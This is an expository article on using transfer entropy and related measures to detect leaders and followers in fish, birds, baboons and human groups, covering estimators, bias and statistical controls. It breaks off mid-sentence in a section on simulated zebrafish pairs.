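# Detecting leaders and followers in animal and human groups with transfer entropy

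## What transfer entropy measures and what counts as a leader

Transfer entropy is a statistic from information theory. It measures how much the past of one variable, the source, reduces uncertainty about the next state of another, the target, beyond what the target's own past reveals. The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced it in 2000, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, for any two quantities recorded together over time. Researchers have since applied it to brain signals, share prices, the weather and groups of moving animals.

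Cameras and GPS tags can now record the position of every member of a school or flock many times a second, and people with this data usually want to know who leads. Those who use transfer entropy conclude that fish A leads fish B if A's past movements help predict B's next turn more than B's help predict A's. Whether they are right depends on both what transfer entropy measures and what they mean by leading.

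### Four meanings of "leader"

Observers of animals have used "leader" to mean the individual in front, the one that moves first, the one that knows most, or the one with the most influence. Sometimes a single animal fits all four descriptions, but often different animals fit them.

Position is the easiest sign of leadership to see, but it is a poor guide by itself, since a sheepdog steers its flock from behind, as Garland, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour*. Still, being in front and having influence tend to go together. *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence* (2022), which used GPS data from five groups of wild meerkats, reports that the more influential animals spent more time at the front. People behave similarly. In *Nonverbal leadership emergence in walking groups* (2020),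 two groups of four volunteers crossed a room together while changing heading or speed. Those in the front row usually led, because those behind could see them, but one person led more than 60% of the time whatever their position.

Moving first is little sign of leadership unless others follow. *Inferring influence and leadership in moving animal groups* (Strandburg-Peshkin, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2018) describes a troop of olive baboons that departed only when one particular old female set off. Other baboons could start to move, but whether the troop left depended on whether she joined them. An animal can also influence a group by staying still, which a list of who set off first would miss. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024) counts both starting a movement and holding others back by refusing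 to move as forms of influence.

Informed individuals can influence a group without speaking or signalling. In *Leadership in Moving Human Groups* (Boos, Pritz and colleagues, 2014), people played a computer game in which each player saw only the moves of adjacent players, and an informed minority brought an uninformed majority to its own goal. But who counts as informed depends on the question. In Garland and colleagues' caribou example, older animals may guide the migration as a whole, while pregnant or nursing females, who need more food, pull the herd towards better grazing along the way. A male herding females during the rut is influential but has little to do with where the migration goes. Garland and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify informed leaders from movement data without further knowledge of the animals.

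Influence is the only one of the four that transfer entropy bears on directly. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues define it causally: an individual has influence if its actions change what its group-mates do, and it leads if it does so repeatedly. Among two or more individuals that affect each other, the leader in this sense is the one that influences the others more than they influence it. A claim that an individual leads must also specify what it influences, since influence over direction and influence over speed varied somewhat independently in the meerkats.

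In *Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information*, Daftari, Mayo and colleagues (2024) use a footrace to show that one individual can be ahead of others without influencing them. The runners behind appear to follow the one in front, but each is running for the finish line. Spectators know this because they understand what a race is, but nobody has that kind of background knowledge about ducks flying in a V or ants walking in single file. Daftari and colleagues therefore propose that, at a minimum, a leader must affect a follower more than the reverse, and the follower must react after a delay. In the data, the follower's present movement should be strongly associated with the leader's past movement, while the leader's present movement should be only weakly associated, or not associated at all, with the follower's past movement. They call this asymmetry necessary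 but not sufficient, because an animal that acts later may have made its own decision more slowly.

### Entropy, mutual information and the formula

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before one sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, since a guess of heads will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has none. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

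H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | X), is how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is the same in both directions. If A's heading provides 0.3 bits about B's heading, then B's heading provides 0.3 bits about A's, so mutual information cannot be used to tell a leader from a follower. Comparing B's current heading with A's heading a moment earlier gives a different value for each direction. Schreiber considered this an improvement but a somewhat arbitrary one, because two individuals with a common history, or under a common outside influence, also share information at a lag.

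His alternative compares two forecasts of the target's next state. One forecaster knows only the target's present state, and the other knows the source's present state too. Transfer entropy is the gap between their uncertainties. In its simplest one-step form, which *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) also gives, with X as the source and Y as the target:

TE(X→Y) = H(Y next | Y now) − H(Y next | Y now, X now)

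If X adds nothing, the two terms are equal and the transfer entropy is zero. It cannot be negative, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. It also cannot exceed the term on the left, so if a target is already predictable from its own past, any source can add almost nothing.

Schreiber's original formula lets each "now" extend back over several past states, and the number of states is the history length. The formula averages a quantity called local transfer entropy over all moments. To calculate it at one moment, divide the probability that the better-informed forecaster gave to what the target did by the probability that the other forecaster gave, and take the logarithm. Local transfer entropy can be negative. For example, if B usually copies A, but A veers left while B goes right, knowing about A made the forecast worse at that moment. Schreiber also noted that one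 can give both forecasters the past of a third party, such as a known outside influence, so that neither gains from it unfairly. This is called conditional transfer entropy.

To decide who leads in a pair, researchers compute the transfer entropy in both directions and subtract. If the value from A to B minus the value from B to A is positive, A is the leader. Butail, Mwaffo and Porfiri (2016) apply this standard rule in *Model-free information-theoretic approach to infer leadership in pairs of zebrafish*. The net value doesn't show how strongly the pair interacts, since it is zero both for two fish that respond strongly and equally to each other and for two fish in separate tanks.

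### A leader and a follower with two states each

In *Inferring directional interactions in collective dynamics*, De Lellis, Ruiz Marín and Porfiri (2022) built a model simple enough to work through by hand. A leader and a follower are each in state 0 or state 1, which could represent swimming clockwise or anticlockwise round a tank. At every step, the leader switches state with a fixed probability, its noise setting, regardless of what the follower does. The follower copies the leader's state from the previous step with a probability equal to the coupling. Otherwise, it switches or stays according to its own noise setting.

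When both noise settings and the coupling are 0.5, the leader tosses a fair coin at every step. The follower copies the leader's last state half the time and tosses its own coin the other half. Half of those tosses match the leader's last state by chance, so the follower matches it with probability 0.5 + 0.25, or 75%.

The follower's present state reflects an earlier toss by the leader, which is independent of the leader's present toss, so someone who knows only the follower's present state has 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state. If they also know the leader's present state, they can correctly predict the follower's next state three times in four, which reduces their uncertainty to H(0.25) = 0.81 bits. The transfer entropy from leader to follower is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

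In the other direction, from follower to leader, the leader's next state is a fair coin toss whatever the follower does. Both forecasters face 1 bit of uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 0 and the net value is 0.19 bits in the leader's favour. Transfer entropy is not proportional to the coupling. With these noise settings, a coupling of 1 gives 1 bit, but a coupling of 0.5, where the follower copies half the time, gives only 0.19 bits.

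### Lagged correlation and Granger causality

The classic method for finding leaders in moving groups is older and simpler than transfer entropy. It scores how closely bird A's direction at one moment agrees with bird B's direction a little later, then averages the score over the flight. Repeating this for many lags shows which lag gives the best agreement. If B's direction agrees best with the one A had a third of a second before, A leads. *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks* (Nagy et al., 2010) ranked pigeons this way and found average delays of about 0.37 seconds. *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) orders birds by the same kind of delay.

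Time-lagged correlation takes little computation and requires no theory of how the animals interact, which is why Sridhar, Davidson and colleagues (2023) chose it for *Inferring social influence in animal groups across multiple timescales*. Their results also depended heavily on the length of the stretches of data they analysed. Influence in schools of golden shiners and flocks of pigeons looked fairly evenly spread over 7-second stretches, but a few individuals seemed to dominate over 60-second stretches. Butail and colleagues add that correlation detects only linear relations, is sensitive to noise, and works poorly when the delay varies because the animals change speed.

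A more basic problem is that lagged correlation doesn't account for what the follower's or leader's own past already predicts. In the two-state model, suppose the coupling and the follower's noise stay at 0.5, but the leader keeps its previous state 90% of the time instead of choosing each state by coin toss. The follower's present state then reflects the leader's state one step earlier, which the leader probably still holds. The follower's state therefore helps predict the leader's next state, even though the follower has no influence on the leader. The table compares transfer entropy with lagged mutual information, the information-theoretic counterpart of lagged correlation, for both versions of the leader.

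| Leader's behaviour | Measure | Leader to follower (bits) | Follower to leader (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each step | Lagged mutual information | 0.19 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each step | Transfer entropy | 0.19 | 0 |
| Keeps its state 90% of the time | Lagged mutual information | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Keeps its state 90% of the time | Transfer entropy | 0.16 | 0 |

Transfer entropy from follower to leader stays at zero because the follower's state adds no information about the leader's next state beyond what the leader's present state already provides. De Lellis and colleagues tested a harder case, with a leader that switches state 95% of the time and a follower inclined to switch only 5% of the time. They simulated 1,000 recordings of 2,000 steps for each coupling strength. Lagged mutual information falsely detected an influence of the follower on the leader in every recording.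 Transfer entropy did so in about 5% of them, roughly the rate expected with a significance threshold of 0.05.

Daftari and colleagues defend lagged measures, arguing that one should look at the whole curve of lagged mutual information against delay rather than at one chosen lag. In their model, the curve peaks at the follower's reaction time, and its asymmetry shows the direction of influence. Estimating the curve also takes far less data than estimating transfer entropy, which matters when recordings are short.

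Conditioning on the past doesn't cure every fault of the older method, however. Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014), in *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*, simulated particles that each held a place on a shared winding path and did not respond to each other at all. When one travelled behind the other, lagged correlation made the front particle seem to turn first and the rear one seem to follow. Transfer entropy would be open to the same mistake, since the particle in front reaches every bend first and its heading really does help to forecast the heading of the one behind. It is the footrace again, on a track with corners. (Perna and colleagues remark that real animals have no path laid out for them in advance, so it is often reasonable to credit the one in front with choosing the route.)

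Granger causality, a method from econometrics, is much closer to transfer entropy. It also compares two forecasts, but makes them with linear regression. One regression predicts the target from its own past, and the other adds the source's past. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats when the variables have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. For such data the choice between them is a matter of convenience, and Granger causality has a known sampling distribution, which makes significance easier to test.

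Animal movement is often far from Gaussian. Zebrafish, for instance, swim in bursts and then coast, so their turning rate shows small fluctuations with sudden large spikes. A linear regression can also miss some relations entirely. Suppose the source sends 0 or 1 at random, and the target switches between its two states whenever the source sends 1 and keeps its state whenever the source sends 0. The target's next state is uncorrelated with either the source's signal or the target's present state. Linear Granger causality is therefore zero, while transfer entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a target with two states.

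### Prediction and cause

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use the same reversing example in *Information Flows?* to make a well-known objection to the name "transfer entropy". Neither the source's past nor the target's past alone helps predict the target's next state, but the two together determine it. James and colleagues therefore argue that the 1 bit belongs to the pair, and that it is a mistake to credit it all to the source as something "transferred". They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject the picture of information flowing from one party to the other.

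The objection matters less when the goal is to find leaders. A source that decides when the target reverses influences it in the ordinary sense, even if the effect depends on which way the target was facing. James and other colleagues later proposed intrinsic mutual information, which aims to remove the joint part and keep only what the source contributes alone. De Lellis and colleagues tested it on the 95%/5% version of their model. It indicated influence from follower to leader in about 48% of recordings, compared with 5% for transfer entropy. So although intrinsic mutual information describes information flow better, it was worse at detecting leaders in that model and, with coarse data, in a second model with moving particles.

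A deeper difficulty is that transfer entropy is calculated only from observations. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) distinguish how much knowing the source's state helps to predict the target from how much the target would change if somebody changed the source's state. Transfer entropy measures only the first. They illustrated the difference with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that update by a fixed rule from their own state and their two neighbours' states. In large regions of the pattern, every cell repeats a short cycle, so its own past predicts it almost perfectly and transfer entropy from its neighbour is nearly zero. Yet the cell keeps to its cycle only because of its neighbours, and forcing a neighbour into a different state would have changed it. Averaged over the whole pattern, transfer entropy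 from the left-hand neighbour was 0.08 bits, while a measure based on imposed changes gave 0.52 bits.

The two-state model can produce the same gap. Suppose the coupling is 1, so that the follower always copies the leader, and the leader changes state only once in twenty steps. The leader fully controls the follower, but transfer entropy is just 0.29 bits, because the follower's next state can be guessed correctly from its present state 95% of the time. If the leader never changes state, transfer entropy is zero.

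*Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) quantifies this loss exactly for linear systems. The causal response is how far the target's next state shifts, relative to the noise, when the source fluctuates by a typical amount. For a pair, Granger causality equals this response multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between source and target. At a correlation of 0.8, 64% of the response is lost, and for Gaussian variables transfer entropy shrinks accordingly. The more closely two animals move together, the less of their influence on each other these measures capture. In a pair, this does not by itself change which animal is identified as the leader. The correlation is the same in both directions, so in the one-step linear case both lose the same fraction and the net value keeps its sign. But the net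 value is smaller, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero in a short recording.

The opposite error, in which transfer entropy is positive although one individual doesn't influence the other, usually comes from something outside the pair. Schreiber analysed data from a 1991 time-series contest, recorded from a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. Transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction, but he noted that both could be responding to a common external trigger. Conditioning on the trigger would help, but that requires a recording of it.

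Barnett and colleagues state that one can identify a system's physical causes unambiguously only by perturbing the system and observing the consequences. For a moving group, that means making one individual do something it would not have done otherwise, or removing it, and then watching the rest. If someone held back the runner in front, the others would still head for the finish line, but holding back the old female baboon would keep the others from leaving, if the observation of her troop was right.

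## Preparing the recordings, estimating the value and testing it against chance

Cameras and GPS tags record positions. To compute transfer entropy from these, researchers have to decide which feature of the movement to use, how often to sample it, what response delay to assume and how much of each animal's past to include. They then need a way to estimate probabilities from a limited recording. They also need a baseline to compare the result with, because estimated transfer entropy is rarely zero, even between animals that have never met.

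### Heading, speed, turning or position

The choice of variable determines which kind of leadership is measured. *Speed-mediated properties of schooling*, a study of fish, used headings, while *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, a study of search-and-rescue teams with elected leaders, used speeds. An individual that leads in heading may not lead in speed, as with the meerkats.

Heading is the natural choice for finding out who decides where a group goes. But two fish circling a tank share a heading for long stretches whether or not they pay attention to each other, so only their turns are very informative. Heading is also an angle, so the analysis has to treat 359° and 1° as 2° apart, not 358°. Tracking software can also get the heading wrong. In the golden shiner recordings of Daftari and colleagues, it sometimes confused a fish's head with its tail, which made the heading jump by nearly 180°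 between frames. The researchers replaced any such jump with the previous value.

Turning rate and curvature show when an animal changes course, which is why Roy, Howes and colleagues (2019) chose curvature in *Extracting Interactions between Flying Bat Pairs Using Model-Free Methods*. But curvature is noisy because it depends on acceleration, and a small error in position becomes a large error in acceleration. If a slightly different amount of smoothing changes which animal appears to lead, the analysis is probably detecting artifacts of the tracking software.

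Position needs no such processing, but an animal in the open can keep drifting further from where it started. Daftari and colleagues illustrate the problem with a random walker, a point that takes random steps along a line. The mutual information between its positions at time t and τ steps later is ½ log(1 + t/τ), which grows without limit as t increases. For positions ten steps apart, it is 1.7 bits after 100 steps and 3.3 bits after 1,000, although the walker's behaviour never changes. If the walker moves round a ring instead, the value levels off once the walker has had time to circle many times. Position is therefore a reasonable variable for animals in a tank but a poor one for animals on migration. Clearly different values from the first and second halves of a recording are a warning sign.

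One can also reduce movement to a few symbols. *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal* coded each zebrafish, and the robot among them, as moving clockwise or anticlockwise. *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors* coded the pauses and rotations of ants and termites. Symbols work well with short recordings, but a slight turn and a sharp one may get the same symbol.

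### Sampling interval and delay

If the sampling interval is too long, the follower responds between samples. In the two-state model with a coin-tossing leader, the transfer entropy from leader to follower was 0.19 bits. Recording only every second step would reduce it to zero, because the follower's next recorded state depends on a toss that was not recorded.

Sampling too often also weakens the signal. At 40 frames a second, a fish's heading barely changes from one frame to the next, so the source adds little information about the next heading. Transfer entropy is measured per step, so 0.1 bits with steps of 0.2 seconds is not the same result as 0.1 bits with steps of one second.

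The search-team study averaged speed over one-second intervals so that each value would depend mainly on the one just before it, as the simple formula assumes. The robot study sampled direction every 0.2 seconds. Roy and colleagues instead added points by interpolation, resampling bat flights filmed at 25 or 60 frames a second to 180 points a second. This produces a smooth curve but adds no evidence about the bats.

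Assuming the wrong delay can hide influence, just as choosing the wrong interval can. If the leader moves by coin toss and the follower responds one step later, an analyst who assumes a two-step delay again gets a transfer entropy of zero. *Speed-mediated properties of schooling* assumed a delay of 100 milliseconds for every pair. *Speed, slope, and synchrony* took its delays from lagged correlation, which is convenient but favours linear responses.

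A more thorough approach is to compute transfer entropy over a range of delays and look for a peak. A real response should produce a broad peak around the reaction time, while a spike at a single delay is more likely to be chance. Picking the highest of, say, twenty values biases the result upward, so the control data must go through the same search. The delay need not be the same in both directions, since two animals may react at different speeds. Some pairs show no usable lag, and *Detection of Anticipatory Dynamics between a Pair of Zebrafish* warns that its own time-lag method fails in that case.

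### How much of the past to include

If the target history is too short, transfer entropy credits the source with information that the target's own past would have provided. Suppose a leader repeats what it did two steps earlier 90% of the time, and a follower always copies the leader's previous state. The follower's present state then matches what the leader did one step ago, which the leader will probably repeat next. If the calculation includes only the leader's present state, it gives 0.53 bits from follower to leader, although the follower has no influence. If it includes the leader's present and previous states, the value drops to zero.

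The practical test of whether the target's history is long enough is to lengthen it and see whether the transfer entropy falls. *Speed-mediated properties of schooling* used three past headings of the target to keep the effect of its own past from being counted as transfer. The source and target histories can differ in length, and the robot study's formula has a separate length for each.

Sometimes no fixed length of history is enough. Santana and Ferreira (2026), in *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains*, give the example of a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the chance of a 1 depends on how long ago the last 1 occurred. An animal whose urge to turn builds up after each turn would behave like this. They prove that, for a class of such processes, estimates from simple counts still converge on the true value as the recording gets longer, provided that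 the dependence on the distant past fades fast enough and no outcome ever becomes nearly impossible. A short recording soon has too little data for long histories, because each extra past state multiplies the number of situations for which the analyst needs data.

### Binning, kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators

Nobody knows the probabilities behind the two forecasts for a real animal, so they have to come from the recording.

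Binning is the simplest way to estimate the probabilities. The analyst divides headings into, say, four quadrants and counts how often each combination of states occurs. If the target was heading north 200 times and turned east after 50 of them, the estimated probability of turning east is one in four. Binning suits behaviour that has only a few distinct states. For continuous movement, the estimate depends on where the bin boundaries lie, and Barnett and Bossomaier (2012) warn in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* that finer bins may not bring it steadily closer to the true value.

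For each moment in the recording, a kernel estimator finds the other moments that resemble it to within a chosen radius, so it needs no fixed boundaries. Let n₁ be the number of moments with a similar target past, and n₂ the number of those in which the target's next state is also similar. The probability of that next state, given only the target's past, is roughly n₂/n₁. Let n₃ be the number of moments in which the pasts of both target and source are similar, and k the number of those in which the target's next state is also similar. Given the source's past as well, the probability is roughly k/n₃. The transfer entropy estimate is the average over the recording of the logarithm of (k/n₃)/(n₂/n₁). The method's weakness is that it uses the same radius throughout. A large radius blurs details where the data are dense, but a small one leaves rare manoeuvres with no neighbours to count.

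The nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, known as KSG, lets the radius vary. The analyst fixes k, often at four or so, and at each moment takes the distance to the kth most similar moment as the radius, so that it is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. The method then counts n₁, n₂ and n₃ within that distance. The estimate in nats is the average over the recording of

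ψ(k) + ψ(n₁ + 1) − ψ(n₂ + 1) − ψ(n₃ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large counts and corrects for small ones. A small k follows fine detail but makes the estimate noisy, and a large k smooths over both noise and detail. *Speed-mediated properties of schooling* used four neighbours, and *Speed, slope, and synchrony* used two.

KSG is usually the better choice for continuous data, but it also has errors, and they can be negative. Papana, Kyrtsou and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of resampling methods for causality testing*, simulated three unconnected chaotic series 1,000 times and estimated the conditional transfer entropy between them with ten neighbours. The true value was zero, but for one pair the average estimate was −0.006 with 512 points and −0.009 with 2,048. The true quantity can never be negative. Because its estimates can average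 below zero when there is no influence, zero is not a reliable baseline for judging them.

### Why binned estimates come out too high

Transfer entropy estimates from binned data are nearly always too high. A forecast that also uses the source has more categories, so it can fit chance patterns in a finite recording more closely. Even an irrelevant source will therefore appear to improve the forecast a little.

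How much it appears to help follows from a theorem. Barnett and Bossomaier proved that if the true transfer entropy is zero, then 2N times the estimate in nats approaches a chi-squared distribution as N, the number of samples, grows. With b bins for each animal and one past state each, the distribution has b(b − 1)² degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the average estimate for two unrelated animals is about

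b(b − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

With 10,000 samples, three bins give 12 degrees of freedom and a bias of 0.001 bits, while ten bins give 810 degrees of freedom and a bias of 0.058 bits. The last column of the table uses the same theorem with two past states of each animal.

| Bins | Bias with 1,000 samples (bits) | Bias with 10,000 samples (bits) | Bias with 10,000 samples and two past states each (bits) |
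|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.058 | 6.4 |

With ten bins and 1,000 samples, the formula gives 0.58 bits when there is no influence, three times the 0.19 bits for the real leader in the two-state model. The formula does not hold in the bottom corner, where it gives an impossible 6.4 bits, since the uncertainty about one of ten states cannot exceed 3.3 bits.

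It holds for independent samples, or for a recording in which the chosen histories capture all of the target's memory. It also requires plenty of data, since approximations of this kind work when every possible outcome occurs many times, according to *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015). With ten bins and one past state each for the target and source, there are 1,000 combinations of the target's next state, its current state and the source's current state. A recording of 10,000 samples would supply ten of each if they were spread evenly, but animal movement is not. With two past states each, there are 100,000 combinations, so the same recording would leave most of them empty. Counting only the combinations that occurred does not solve this, because it underestimates how many are possible.

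Subtracting the formula's value outside these conditions can do more harm than leaving the bias in. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested several corrections on information estimates for artificial neural networks. Where the samples were thinly spread, the standard correction averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits. Close agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that an estimate is right, since the uncorrected estimates varied by only 0.025 bits between runs where samples were thinly spread, compared with 0.148 bits where data were plentiful.

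Much of the bias cancels when one direction is subtracted from the other, but only if both animals use the same number of states. *Statistical inference of lead-lag at various timescales between asynchronous time series* (2022) gives the degrees of freedom for unequal numbers of bins. If one animal has 3 states and an unrelated one has 10, then with 10,000 samples the bias is 0.013 bits from the first to the second and 0.004 bits the other way. The animal with fewer states therefore appears to lead by 0.009 bits. Giving both animals the same bins doesn't always prevent this, because a steady animal may hardly ever enter some of the bins that a restless one uses all the time.

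Slow movement makes this problem worse, because successive frames are then nearly identical. In *Phase synchronization of fish schools through spatial gaps*, de Lamo, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) kept two schools of black neon tetras in the same tank, separated by transparent walls or by an opaque one. Each school swam back and forth along its wall, reversing from time to time. With the opaque wall, the schools reversed independently, and a model fitted to their headings showed no coupling beyond chance. Yet the estimated mutual information between their headings was 0.46 nats. Each ten-minute recording had 30,000 frames, but far fewer independent observations. This estimate is of mutual information and came from a ready-made software routine, but transfer entropy has the same problem. Most studies have no opaque-wall condition, so researchers must construct a control without coupling from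 the data.

### Shuffling, swapping partners and shifting

In a shuffled control, the analyst rearranges the data to remove any influence, then repeats the whole calculation. Doing this a hundred or more times shows how often chance alone produces a value as high as the real one. The meaning of chance here depends on which features of the data the rearrangement preserves.

Shuffling the samples of one series in time is easy, but the resulting test is usually too lenient. Shuffling preserves how often each state occurs but destroys the rhythm of the series. Two slow-moving animals can head the same way for a minute by coincidence, but a shuffled series never holds a heading that long, so the control values come out too low and the coincidence is mistaken for influence. *Disentangling cardiovascular control mechanisms during head-down tilt via joint transfer entropy*, a study of heartbeat,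 blood pressure and breathing, used both shuffling and time shifts as controls for this reason. Shuffling the heartbeat series removed its dependence on its own past as well as its links to the other two series, while shifting those two in time removed only the links.

A more careful version shuffles the source only among moments when the target was in the same state. *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations* did this with data on gun purchases, also matching the values of the conditioning variables. This preserves the relation between the source and the target's present state, and tests whether the source improves prediction of the target's next state. Of all the controls, this is the closest to the definition of transfer entropy, but it still disrupts the source's rhythm and depends on the target's history being long enough.

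Swapping partners pairs animal A from one recording with animal B from another. Each keeps its own rhythm, and both were doing the same kind of thing in the same kind of place, but they never met. *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty* built 13,260 such pairs from the heartbeats of people who had worked with a partner, to rule out the possibility that partners matched only because they had the same task. The ant and termite study and Roy and colleagues also used swapped partners.

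Swapping needs many comparable recordings. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* considers the test relatively easy with about twenty or more independent trials, and compares having a single trial to being a doctor who wants to know whether diabetes and vision loss are associated but has only one patient. Swapping also can't remove the effect of an event that occurs in only one recording. If a door slams and both fish bolt, their shared fright looks like interaction because the partners swapped in from other days did not hear the slam.

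Shifting one series in time against the other works with a single recording. De Lamo and colleagues shifted one school's headings by a random time longer than the 2.28 seconds over which a school's heading stayed related to its earlier values, and wrapped the end of the series round to the beginning. They estimated the bias as the average mutual information over 500 such shifts. After they subtracted it, the mutual information agreed with their model's prediction at every distance between the schools.

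Wrapping joins the last frame to the first, creating a transition that never happened. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* avoids this by trimming both ends of one series and sliding the other along it. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, gives a guarantee for this type of test. If the series are independent and one is shifted by every amount from −N to N steps, the probability that the unshifted value is among the m highest is at most m/(N + 1). With N = 19, the unshifted value must exceed all 38 shifted ones to be significant at the 5% level. The guarantee requires at least one series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Two fish that both tire over half an hour fail this condition, and their shared decline can look like a connection.

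| Control | What it leaves intact | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one series in time | How often each state occurs | The series are unrelated, and the shuffled one has no memory |
| Shuffle the source among moments with the same target state | The relation between the source and the target's present | The source adds nothing about the target's next state |
| Swap partners between recordings | Each individual's rhythm, the setting and the task | Partners are no more related than strangers in the same situation |
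| Shift one series | Each individual's rhythm in this recording | The two series are independent |

A test that rejects independence does not show which series leads. If B follows A, the two series are dependent, so the values in both directions may exceed those from the shifted data. The false 0.53 bits from follower to leader in the short-history example would easily do so. Papana and colleagues ran simulations in which the first series drove the second and the second drove the third. When they resampled only the source, their test also reported influences that did not exist. Resampling the target as well reduced the number of false influences, but with strong coupling every method they tried often reported a direct influence of the first series on the third.

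Claiming that A leads requires testing the net value itself. With many pairs, one can test whether the net values favour one role, such as the informed fish or the one in front, more than they would if roles were assigned at random within each pair. This test doesn't assume that the two animals ignore each other. The roles must be assigned without using the transfer entropy, because otherwise the animal labelled the leader will always have the higher value.

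### The golden shiner study

Daftari and colleagues designed an experiment around these statistical requirements. They put pairs of golden shiners, a small schooling fish, in a roughly ring-shaped tank with outer and inner diameters of 125 cm and 26 cm. The ring kept the fish circulating through the same positions, so that the distribution of those positions could settle. After giving the fish ten minutes to get used to the tank, the researchers filmed them for thirty minutes at 40 frames a second. Brighter light and water only 4 cm deep made some pairs uneasy, and these pairs spent much more of their time circling together.

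Thirty minutes at that rate is 72,000 frames, but Daftari and colleagues did not use every frame as a sample, because samples must be far enough apart that they are no longer correlated. In simulations of the random walker on a ring, using every frame greatly inflated the mutual information, while using pairs of points at least 300 steps apart reproduced the true curve. For the fish, they divided the recording into windows and drew one moment from each, most often from near the middle. They repeated the draw to get several datasets, and they recommend widening the window until the curve stops changing. For a simulated leader and follower, the curve stopped changing at a window of 2.5 seconds, though much shorter windows already put the peak in the right place. The published curve for the fish uses half-second windows, which give about 3,600 samples. With windows this short, the position of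 the peak is more trustworthy than its height.

Daftari and colleagues then computed the curve of lagged mutual information between the two fish's positions, which needs less data than transfer entropy because it involves two quantities at a time instead of three or more. For binned data with ten bins and 10,000 samples, the formula in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives a bias of 0.006 bits, a tenth of the figure for transfer entropy. The exact numbers differ for KSG, the estimator Daftari and colleagues used. The curve peaked at a lag of about 0.53 seconds with the fish that usually swam in front as the leader, and had no peak with the other fish as the leader.

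The result is more informative about the method than about shiners. Daftari and colleagues chose this one recording because the fish in it seemed to lead and follow for nearly the whole half hour, and they acknowledge that it supports no general conclusion about the species. The fish also traded places about fifteen times, and nobody had fixed a leader in advance, so the only check on the result was which fish was in front.

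Like lagged correlation, the less demanding measure doesn't account for the follower's own past. *Dynamical coupling during collective animal motion* (2013) conditions on the follower's present for that reason, whereas *Dynamics of Information Exchange in Zebrafish* (2024) identified the leader of a pair from the position of the peak alone. Daftari and colleagues are more cautious. They regard the curve as a test of an existing hypothesis, and recommend transfer entropy when there is no definite hypothesis, even though it is more demanding.

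Their test also assumes that fish that don't interact give a flat curve, as two independent fish swimming similar laps did in their simulation. But for Perna and colleagues' particles on their winding path, a curve computed from headings would have a peak. A peak is therefore better evidence of following in a plain ring, with position as the variable, than on a route with bends.

### What a paper must report

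Readers can judge a verdict of leadership only if the paper gives:

- the variable, with any smoothing, interpolation or repair of tracking errors
- the sampling interval, and the number of roughly independent samples as well as the number of frames
- the delay in each direction, how the researchers chose it, and whether the controls went through the same search
- the history lengths of source and target, and the result with a longer target history
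- the estimator, its setting (bins, radius or number of neighbours) and the units
- the type of control, the number of control datasets and the hypothesis they test
- both directional values beside their control averages, and the uncertainty of the net value
- how many recordings there were, and how the researchers picked the ones they analysed

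## Tests on fish when the leader is known

Most animal studies, like the one on golden shiners, have no known leader to check a result against. Kang, Escobedo and colleagues point out in *Decoding social integration in schooling fish using closed-loop real-virtual interactions* that trajectories alone do not reveal unambiguously which neighbour is driving a fish. If transfer entropy identifies fish A as the leader and there is no other evidence, researchers cannot tell whether the result is right. To learn how often the method errs, they have to test it on pairs whose leader they have fixed themselves.

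Researchers have tested transfer entropy on pairs of fish with a known leader in two ways. In simulations, they write equations for two fish and remove the leader's response to the follower. This fixes the influence in both directions, but the follower is only as realistic as its equations. In tank experiments, they move a replica fish along a preset path near a live one. The follower is then a real animal that cannot influence the replica, but it may ignore the replica, so the experiment fixes the influence in only one direction.

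### Simulated pairs of zebrafish

Butail and colleagues took the first approach. Each of their simulated fish swims at a constant speed while its turn rate varies at random, with occasional sudden jumps that imitate the bursts of real zebrafish. The partner draws the fish's turn rate towards a target:

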